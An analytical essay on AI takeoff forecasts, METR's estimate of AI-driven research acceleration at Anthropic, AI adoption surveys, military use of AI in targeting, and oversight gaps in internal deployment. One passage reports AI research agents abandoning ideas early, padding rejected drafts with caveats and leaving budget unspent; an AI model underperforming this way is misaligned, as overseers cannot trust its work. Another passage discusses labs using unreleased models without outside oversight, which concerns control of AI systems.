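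| Intelligence explosion | Superintelligence | Whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find |

Better coding matters less in the later stages because the company runs short of computing power for its experiments, so the fastest runs of the model depend on research taste alone. If taste improves quickly enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even on the same computers. In other runs the acceleration fades, and AI reaches superintelligence only after the company has added much more computing power. After adjusting the model's output by judgement, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance within three years.

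The model predicted that coding would be fully automated three to five years later than the group's model for *AI 2027* had predicted. Most of the change came from better modeling of how AI speeds up research, which assumed a smaller speedup from AI that can do only part of the work. Events in 2026 were evidence against this correction.

Kwa's model has 8 parameters, while the AI Futures Model has 33. The larger model is very sensitive to some of its inputs. One of them, which sets whether time horizons get easier or harder to double, could by itself move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa replaced such details with deliberately cautious assumptions that AI never automates all the research, that the remaining human work limits the speed-up, and that superhuman taste adds no separate gain.

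In the median run, AI automates 99% of AI research by late 2032, and in most runs research output rises by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035. Software improves very quickly in the sample runs, but each doubling takes somewhat longer than the one before. Much of the progress comes from growth in computing power. The pace-first view can therefore hold even if the feedback loop from automated research is weak, as long as companies can keep buying chips and powering them.

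Kwa wrote up the model in about 15 hours and couldn't test it on earlier data because AI did little AI research before 2025. Evidence about the loop has appeared only recently.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR's 11-week study of Anthropic. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

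Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the drop, METR suggested that its figures for Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

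METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues get their figure of 1.7 times for AI's contribution by attributing 80% of a twofold speed-up to AI, since 2^0.8 is roughly 1.7. The 80% is the weakest part of the calculation, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for it. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to combine it.

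The public data fit at least one other explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread of short posts, pointed out after METR's study that OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024. Nobody credited that change to AI agents, which were still poor. It came when OpenAI began using large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to teach models to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up in this way in 2024, so its acceleration in late 2025 might come from the same improvement, made later.

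This account fits the smaller speed-up across all developers, since OpenAI's change came early in METR's comparison period. It is also consistent with METR's view that something other than AI helped at the start. But METR's claim is about what sustains the faster pace now, and its staff saw evidence on this that outsiders have not. A new training method would raise the speed once, after which scores should keep rising at a steady rate, whereas a strong research loop should make them rise faster still during 2027.

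Anthropic may also have gained part of the speed-up by building a larger model. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the points fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its large Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models could explain the whole speed-up by the jump. The scores of unreleased models show that growth was also faster afterwards. On this reading, AI is still speeding up research, but by less than METR's headline figure suggests.

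METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Anthropic's researchers described only "signs of life". The speed-up so far comes from people who use AI heavily, so it can't show what will happen once people are no longer needed.

### How much faster researchers are working

Doubling the overall pace of progress requires researchers to speed up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains the reasoning step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

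1. Capability depends on both algorithms and training computing power. If only algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 because the speed-up itself is uncertain.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
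3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is 10 times.

A tenfold speed-up means that each researcher does ten days of work in one day, which is worth far more than having ten times as many staff. Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to tenfold.

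The match is weaker than it looks because the second step assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. With a labour share of 0.35, the highest in Kwa's model, researchers would have to work 7 to 23 times as fast, and a mid-range share would require an even larger speedup. Direct measurements of how much AI helps also vary widely.

| Measurement | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR study of programmers, published in February 2026 | 1.04 to 1.2 |
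| Private estimate for AI research labour by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt | 1.7 |
| Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 4 |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer, spring 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 |
| Informal reports from Anthropic staff, autumn 2026 | 12 |

The measurements differ partly because they cover different people, tasks and models, and because AI improved a great deal between February and autumn. Some of the spread also comes from error. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, METR thinks its own study gave too low a figure, since programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code volume almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because AI may write more lines of code to do the same job.

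Staff surveys also have problems. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its employee survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. But Anthropic employees' estimates of their coding speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months. That rise would be an illusion only if employees had become steadily more prone to exaggerate, since a constant bias would leave the trend intact.

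In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that coding at the leading companies had sped up by a factor of only 2. If Cotra's reasoning is right, that estimate had become far too low within about two months. The most likely explanations are that the newest internal models help much more than earlier ones, that Anthropic's overall speed-up is nearer 1.3 than 2, or that much of that speed-up has some other cause. There isn't yet enough public evidence to distinguish between them.

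The answer also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra describes the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" as overall progress at twice the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its share offering documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but that those models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold.

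### How the forecasts changed in 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved in the same direction throughout the year. The medians for the Automated Coder came steadily closer.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, the AI Futures Project cited new time-horizon data that led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. The second change is a judgement about what one model's performance means, and another forecaster could have used the same model without making that judgement.

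By August, the group preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding. Its simplest method assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles at a fixed rate. Kokotajlo assumed a starting speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 from an Automated Coder. The speed-up minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. This was later than Kokotajlo's overall median. Lifland, also in the group, thought a delay of decades was possible and put the 90th percentile of his forecast at 2070.

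Lifland and colleagues used several methods to reach their November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending employees' estimates of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. The AI Futures Model gave February 2027 when they kept only runs in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. Its forecast moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, because the speed-up then grows more slowly than in a typical run that reaches 1.7 by November.

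These routes aren't fully independent, because the first and last both depend on METR's estimate of the acceleration. If the true figure is near 1.3, both dates move later. A speed-up this large by November was also very unlikely under the group's model, and its members couldn't firmly conclude why the model was wrong. The group's candid account of the failure makes the forecast easier to judge, but the group still produced the earliest date with the same model, filtered to fit one new result.

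Davidson (2026), of the research organisation Forethought, draws a more cautious conclusion in *Updates from METR report*. Davidson separates two questions that people often merge: when AI will fully automate AI research, and whether progress will then keep accelerating. METR's findings are strong evidence for an early date on the first question. Davidson breaks the feedback loop into three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

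METR's findings strengthen the first link a lot and the second only slightly. The first is stronger because AI's contribution to research grew quickly for a modest rise in benchmark scores. On the second, the pace of progress doubled without faster growth in training computing power, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour is almost useless without more computers. But computing power could still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace, and a twofold speed-up is too small to test that. Some algorithms may also work only on very large models, in which case researchers couldn't discover them by running small experiments faster. Lorica notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks.

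There is little evidence for the third link, and it depends on how much recent progress came from ideas being easier to find than people expected. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion is more likely than before but "could still go either way".

### Papers written by AI agents

Research taste is also where outside tests have found AI weakest. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed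 the agents' papers.

They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done the engineering without human help, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions on this point had expected the agents to get stuck in errors. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled the researchers' own early ideas.

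The agents ran into trouble when those ideas didn't work. One had planned up to 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other gave up all its ideas for a detector within 14 hours, after only small tests, and then argued that no such detector could exist. When automatic reviewers repeatedly rejected their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent.

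This was a small and partial test. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and their months of work on the questions may have made them favour their own approach. Some members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the failures recurred when the team repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and the team published the reviews of both papers.

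*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 117 papers by three coding agents, each of which wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics. An automatic reviewer that read only the manuscripts rated the best agent's papers as highly as the average human submission to a leading conference. But when other reviewers could also inspect the code and results, and people assessed the papers, none of the papers met the standard of a top conference. Tests that judge only the manuscript can therefore make automated research look much closer than it is.

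These findings are compatible with METR's, because an agent that handles the engineering can greatly speed up a good researcher even if it can't choose what to work on. But the findings conflict with the fastest forecast. In the typical run of the AI Futures Model that matches METR's estimate, AI already has the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. Kirgis and colleagues' agents, which used public models from a few months earlier, were well short of that. Either Anthropic's internal models had much better taste, or something else produced the speed-up, in which case the February 2027 date loses much of its support.

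### Where success is easy to check

The difference between the engineering and the research may exist because AI improves fastest where success is easy to check. A program passes its tests or fails them, so a company can generate millions of attempts and train a model on those that worked. Nobody has an equally quick test for whether a research question is worth asking. If so, benchmarks with clear answers, which make up most of METR's index, exaggerate how fast AI is improving at research as a whole.

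In 2026, AI systems solved open problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades without success. These results are the hardest to explain for anyone who thinks AI can only do routine work. The solutions took original ideas and long chains of reasoning, so the agents' uncreative papers can't reflect a general inability to be original. Mathematics had also long seemed to depend on the kind of insight people now call research taste, so someone on the pace-first side can reasonably expect similar progress in AI research.

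But mathematics also has the features that make progress quick. Someone had already stated the problem precisely, so the AI system didn't have to decide what was worth proving. A proof can be checked step by step, sometimes by a computer, and a failed attempt uses only computing power. An AI researcher has to choose the question, decide what evidence would answer it, and then pay for experiments whose results may be ambiguous. The results in mathematics are strong evidence that AI can have new ideas, but they don't show that it can judge ideas without a proof or make progress without experiments.

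AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and the questions that Kirgis and colleagues set. Much of it consists of raising a known score, and agents have already beaten human experts at training small language models efficiently. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that no one knows how much such work contributes to the most advanced systems. If such work made up 80% of research and AI did it instantly, research would go five times as fast, even if AI never learned to choose a good question. If it made up 50%, research would go only twice as fast.

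The share could also grow. In the agents' own reviews, the automatic reviewers never accepted a bad paper, and they found many of the same faults as the human experts. If such reviewers could reliably recognise good research, companies could use their verdicts to train better researchers, and open-ended work would become more like mathematics. But both papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reviewers can recognise good research or would reject any paper.

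Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers and with newer models. They could not use Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the ability of the model's public version, Claude Fable 5, to do frontier AI research.

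## Whether AI used only inside laboratories and governments can transform society

*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of an AI system in its own work, before or instead of releasing it to the public. If this use alone can change society, surveys of how many firms and households use AI are a poor measure of AI's effect on society.

The AI Futures Project argues that three users matter most: the AI laboratories, the government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military. Laboratories face little regulation, know how to use AI better than anyone else, and can start using a new model as soon as it works. Officials who use AI to help write rules might remove obstacles to further AI. A laboratory with superintelligence could also influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. On this view, we can learn very little about who will hold power from a hospital that takes 30 years to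 adopt AI.

Nuclear weapons show that a technology can change the world with very few users. A handful of governments own them, and every other government has to take them into account. But building the first ones took mines, factories and tens of thousands of workers, so a technology with few users may still need a lot from the outside world. The amount AI needs depends on what its users are trying to do.

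### Research and cyber operations

Cryptography suits a small group because it needs little more than published papers and computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review. One researcher, who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, found the attack with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was still unreleased according to the blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. For a small version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected computation needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack.

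In October, an internal research version of Claude took less than 30 minutes to solve an old puzzle about widely used American encryption standards, according to *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026). The standards depend on "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explanation, and some people suspected that the agency had picked them to create a secret weakness. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) explains that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with the time on the clock. Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer, checked it by writing a separate version of the procedure. The method gave the NSA at most about a billion possible choices, far too few for the kind of hidden weakness that cryptographers had worried about.

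Neither discovery needed wider adoption of AI. Both relied on published standards and decades of other people's research, which a laboratory can get for free. But neither changed much outside cryptography. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) notes that HAWK was experimental, and Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) says readers don't need to do anything differently.

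Checking the results can also take longer than finding them. Mythos took a week to discover a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. Finding it instantly would have shortened the whole process by only about a fifth. The HAWK attack was easier to check because the researchers could run it and see whether it recovered a key. Anthropic expects human researchers to become the bottleneck as models produce more of this work.

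An attacker who knew of a similar flaw in a system already in use would depend even less on other people. The attacker could keep the flaw secret and would need only a way to reach the target. Repairing the flaw might require a standards body to choose a replacement, software companies to install it and millions of people to update their devices. A laboratory can warn people, as Anthropic warned HAWK's designers in June, a month before publishing, but it can't update everyone's devices. Cyber operations are therefore among the strongest examples for the key-users argument.

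### Maven and the war on Iran

The American armed forces used the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, to choose targets in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said that Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that users can also order a strike in the program and follow its effects. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

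No business or household had to adopt Maven for this to happen, but the military did, and that took years. Project Maven began in 2017 as a programme for labelling drone images, and responsibility for it moved within the Pentagon several times. The Pentagon decided to make the system an official long-term programme only in March 2026, according to *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core U.S. military system, memo says*. Diffusion can therefore be slow even within a key user. Maven also depended on aircraft, missiles and accurate information about each target.

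That information was out of date for a girls' school in the city of Minab. A strike on the first day of the war killed more than 150 people there, including about 120 children. People disagree about how far AI was responsible:

- Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision.
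- The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people and old data. Satellite images had shown new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with old ones.
- An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Investigators found that the military missed the analyst's note and that its systems did not exchange information, according to a Los Angeles Times report described in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
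- Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The targeting platform itself contained such alerts, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relates.

These accounts can all be true, because software can recommend a target based on old data and officers can approve it without checking. Claude was part of Maven, but its role is less clear. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that it apparently was not decisive in choosing them. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

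Maven's speed probably did not make human review impossible, even at a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. If a careful check takes half an hour, a thousand checks would take 500 hours, which 42 analysts could do in one 12-hour shift each. Checks also need recent images and a commander willing to wait, but the military could have expanded its checking along with its targeting. There is little reason to assume that faster targeting brings greater care. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that the introduction of Maven's AI targeting had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

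The pace of the strikes did not decide the war either. By July, the American commander had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. In November, Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. AI shortened the planning, but the United States still had no way to turn destroyed targets into a settlement. One war is limited evidence, and a different enemy might have given in. The war had large effects, but the United States has fought large bombing campaigns without AI, so it is hard to say how many of them came from Maven.

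### Advice to officials

AI advice can have large effects quickly when an official has the power to act alone, such as a president who can set tariffs by decree. An AI system can also draft a budget overnight, but a legislature still has to vote for it, and a new law may also have to survive a court challenge.

The AI Futures Project expects AI to help with this too, by making its users better at influencing other people. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues make that more plausible than it was in 2025. But their participants were members of the public, who don't face pressure from elections and party leaders as legislators do. A legislator's opponents can also ask an AI system for arguments. The advantage would be greatest if one side had a much better model and the other sides didn't know about it, so this route depends more on secrecy than the other routes do.

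### Drug development and other physical bottlenecks

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better model doesn't supply the experiments, factories or consent that most large changes need. An AI system might design an excellent new chip in an afternoon, for example, but a company would still need a factory to make it, machines from specialised suppliers, a connection to the electricity grid and permission to build.

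Drug development shows how much these steps can matter. Durations vary widely between drugs, but suppose that discovery and laboratory work take 5 years, and that clinical trials and the regulator's review take another 8. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the total is

5/10 + 8 = 8.5 years

instead of 13. A tenfold improvement in one stage makes the whole process only about one and a half times as fast.

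| Change | Discovery | Trials and review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 8 years | 13 years |
| Discovery takes a tenth of the time | 0.5 years | 8 years | 8.5 years |
| Trials and review take half the time | 5 years | 4 years | 9 years |
| Both | 0.5 years | 4 years | 4.5 years |

Halving the time for trials and review saves almost as much as the tenfold improvement in discovery. This is why Kapoor and colleagues want to study how to reform drug testing. A laboratory can't reform testing alone, because the change also requires regulators, hospitals and volunteer patients.

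The example leaves out that better discovery could also raise the share of drugs that succeed in trials. If one in ten drugs that enter trials works, and AI raises this to one in five, patients would get twice as many new drugs from the same number of trials, although each drug would take as long as before. If AI only produced more candidates of the same quality, the hospitals that run trials would soon have more than they could test.

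The AI Futures Project rejects the idea that learning from the real world must be slow. Self-driving cars took decades to develop, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay may reflect how inefficiently current AI learns from data. An AI that learned more efficiently might need fewer patients in a trial. This is a good answer where a shortage of data causes the delay, but some of the delay comes from waiting for outcomes to occur. To find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, even a perfect learner has to wait five years, unless a simulation or an early blood test can reliably predict the result.

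A few users could therefore do a lot of damage with AI, and perhaps build much better AI, without much cooperation from anyone else, but they couldn't make the public healthier or richer on their own. People who make the key-users argument need to explain how hospitals would change if they expect AI to cure most diseases within a few years, but not if they are mainly worried about a coup or a loss of control.

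### Who pays for the laboratories

A laboratory also needs money for chips, electricity and staff. Most of it comes from customers, or from investors who expect more customers later. If sales stopped growing and investors stopped contributing, a company could continue at its current rate for

time left = cash / (yearly spending − yearly revenue)

A hypothetical company with $60 billion in cash that earns $40 billion a year and spends $80 billion would run out of money in 18 months. If it had to raise its spending to $120 billion a year after the first year to train its next model, it would run out in 15.

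Progress would continue after the cash ran out, because the company would still have its revenue. If serving customers costs $20 billion a year, the money left for research and training would fall from $60 billion to $20 billion. The company could also keep its existing chips and have AI look for better algorithms, although a shortage of computing power for experiments might slow the research.

The effect of a stall in adoption therefore depends on how soon AI can automate AI research. Lifland and colleagues, who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, can reasonably think the money will last. But no plausible cash reserve would last until 2040, Ege Erdil's median date for full automation. On a forecast like Erdil's, even a laboratory that cares only about its internal models needs customers to keep paying for more than a decade. Slow diffusion could then reduce the pace of capability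 progress by cutting off research funding.

But laboratories need a narrower kind of adoption than the diffusion Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. Customers have to pay for AI but don't have to reorganise their work around it. A company can also sell an older model and use the income to develop a better one that it keeps to itself, as companies do in the Centre for Future Generations' "Diplomacy" scenario.

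Governments could replace some of the customers. In 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI worth an average of $200 million each. One contract of that size would cover the invented company's $40 billion annual shortfall for less than two days. A government could spend far more if it thought its security depended on AI, but a democratic government would usually need its legislature to approve the money.

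### Oversight of internal use

Internal deployment also creates a governance problem, because many safety rules apply only when a company releases a product. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that testing before release makes sense when the main risk is to the customer. Manufacturers, for example, crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before selling them. But an AI model that a company uses for its own research can create risks before it has any customers, and if the company never releases the model, the tests may never be required. Requiring tests before a company first uses a model internally could avoid this gap.

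In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, expects the most advanced systems to exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that build them. A company can use these systems to automate the work of talented AI researchers, its scarcest resource, while hiding its progress from competitors and outside supervisors. The report warns that this could let a company gain power without any outside check, and that governments have less and less time to set rules. It found that internal deployment appeared to be ungoverned at the time.

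The need for revenue makes it less likely that a company will use its models only internally, since it would have to find another source of money. But if it holds back each model for six months before release, outsiders still can't examine its best model during that time.

Outsiders had gained some access by late 2026, but largely with the companies' permission, as in METR's study of Anthropic. Similarly, the public knows about the HAWK attack because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

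Government use of AI can be harder to oversee because even the company that built a model may not know what the model did. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* that in June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know what role Claude had played in the Minab strike. Amodei said the use hadn't broken the company's rules because a human makes the final decision. Without the Pentagon's records, outsiders can't tell how much that person checked.

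## How fast AI is being adopted and whether better models speed adoption

Outsiders can see little of how laboratories use AI, but many surveys cover its use elsewhere. The two camps disagree about what these surveys show. The AI Futures Project says AI appears to be the fastest-spreading technology ever. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this claim in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* and call most commentary on the subject unserious.

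Part of the trouble is that "adoption" can mean at least five things.

| Measure | Question | Latest figure for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Could people use AI? | 78% of workers are at firms that use it (November 2025) |
| Any use | Do they use it at all? | 62% of adults under 65 (May 2026) |
| Regular use | Did they use it for work last week? | 39% of workers (spring 2026) |
| Share of hours | How much of their work involves it? | 6.3% of working hours (spring 2026) |
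| Depth of delegation | How much work do they hand over to it? | No national figure |

The access figure comes from a survey of executives. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) treats it as an upper limit, since a firm can use AI without giving it to every employee. The figures for use and hours come from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. People usually cite access or any use as evidence that AI is spreading at record speed, and hours as evidence that it is spreading slowly.

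### From 40% of adults to a few per cent of working hours

Both camps' best-known numbers come from an early round of the same survey, conducted in August 2024 and reported in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) defined generative AI, named ChatGPT as an example and asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", then asked about use outside work. In total, 39.4% of adults said they used it at work, outside work or both. Among workers, 28% said they used it for their job, 24% had done so in the past week and 10.6% did so every workday.

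To estimate how much working time involves AI, Bick and colleagues asked people on how many days they had used it and whether they used it for less than 15 minutes a day, 15 minutes to an hour, or longer. For example, someone who works 40 hours over five days and uses AI for 15 minutes to an hour on some but not all of those days would use it for between 0.6% of their working hours (15 minutes on one day) and 9.8% (59 minutes on four days). Adding up everyone's lowest and highest estimates gave 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The total is small mainly because 76% of workers had used no AI at work that week.

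*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026, 62% of adults used generative AI and 45% of workers used it for their job. The researchers' current series, FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, gives 44.6% of adults for the summer of 2024, so the rise since then is smaller than the earlier figure of 39.4% implied.

The share of working hours assisted by generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in spring 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* The older range of 0.5% to 3.5% isn't comparable because the researchers changed the time categories after August 2024. The blog concludes that existing users are relying on AI more heavily, but Bick and colleagues found that weekly hours of AI use per user at work were flat. Dividing the assisted hours by the share of workers who used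 AI that week gives about 15% of a user's working time at the start and 16% at the end. Use per user therefore rose slightly at most, and most of the growth in assisted hours came from new users.

The survey also gives a rough idea of how much work people delegate to AI. Workers reported that AI saved them 1.6% of all working hours in late 2024 and 2.2% in spring 2026, or about 23 and 21 minutes for each hour they spent using it. If many people were spending ten minutes instructing an agent and getting back three hours' worth of work, the national figure would be well over an hour saved per hour of use. The survey figures are workers' own estimates, but they suggest that AI was still mostly helping with tasks and rarely taking them over.

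Hours spent using AI become a worse measure as people delegate more work to it, because an agent that works overnight adds nothing to its user's hours. This is better support for the AI Futures Project's complaint that hours understate AI's importance than the project's own example of the tariffs.

Records of people's chats are hard to interpret as evidence of what they delegate to AI. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with published data from Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. The four sources agreed poorly on which tasks people use AI for, with every pairwise correlation below 0.4. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing documents, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that officially include that task. The software that classifies the chats can detect that someone is editing a document, but not whether it is a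 lawyer's contract or a scientist's report. Chat records also exclude people who don't use AI.

The AI Futures Project suggests that the simplest measure of how much AI matters to people is what they will pay for it. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. The share of American workers using generative AI rose by less than a third in the year to spring 2026. OpenAI also sells to consumers and abroad, so the two figures don't cover exactly the same users, but such a large difference suggests that some customers are spending much more than before. Allen thinks a few areas, such as software engineering, could account for enough use to justify the industry's investments, so revenue can grow very fast even while the typical office worker's habits barely change.

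### The comparison with the personal computer

Bick, Blandin and Deming also compared generative AI with personal computers and the internet, counting from the first mass-market version of each: the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995, and ChatGPT in 2022. Generative AI reached 39% of adults in two years. The internet reached 20% in the same time, and personal computers had reached 20% after three years. Generative AI passed 60% after about three and a half years, compared with six or seven for the internet. Personal computers were still just short of 70% after 22 years.

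Narayanan and Kapoor object that a personal computer was expensive, while anyone can try a chatbot for almost nothing. They also point out that the comparison measures how many people use each technology, but not how much they use it. The study's data support the objection about price. AI's lead nearly disappears at work, where the employer usually buys the computer. There, 28% of workers used generative AI after two years, and 25% used a computer after three. Bick and colleagues attribute AI's overall lead to greater use outside work, probably due to its lower cost and the fact that people can carry it on a phone.

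The AI Futures Project replies that AI may well spread quickly only because it is cheap, but that it will still spread quickly. It also expects the time people spend using AI to rise, and that time has since risen, though not dramatically. This is a sound forecast of how many people will use AI, but it doesn't follow that organisations will change quickly. A low price makes it easy to try a tool but helps much less with the cost of redesigning a company around it.

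A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Facebook, Netflix or Spotify. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it the most misleading evidence on AI adoption. Facebook was of little use until a person's friends joined, Spotify was initially invitation-only, and Netflix started with a small catalogue and a subscription fee. ChatGPT's growth also slowed sharply after curious people had tried it, and the second 100 million users took roughly another year. Two months is too short for people to change how they work, so the chart can't show whether the usual barriers to diffusion have weakened.

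Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI feels different from earlier technologies, and they no longer attribute this mainly to a cognitive bias. People who got the internet in the 1990s had often waited years for prices to fall and had practised using it at work or at a friend's house. A new AI capability reaches hundreds of millions of people at once, and each has to decide whether to use it. They think this immediate access removes one delay and makes diffusion slightly faster, but makes it feel dramatically faster.

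The AI Futures Project puts the share of doctors using ChatGPT for clinical decisions at 76%. Narayanan and Kapoor counter with an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but often for jobs such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

### Why estimates for businesses range from 25% to nearly 90%

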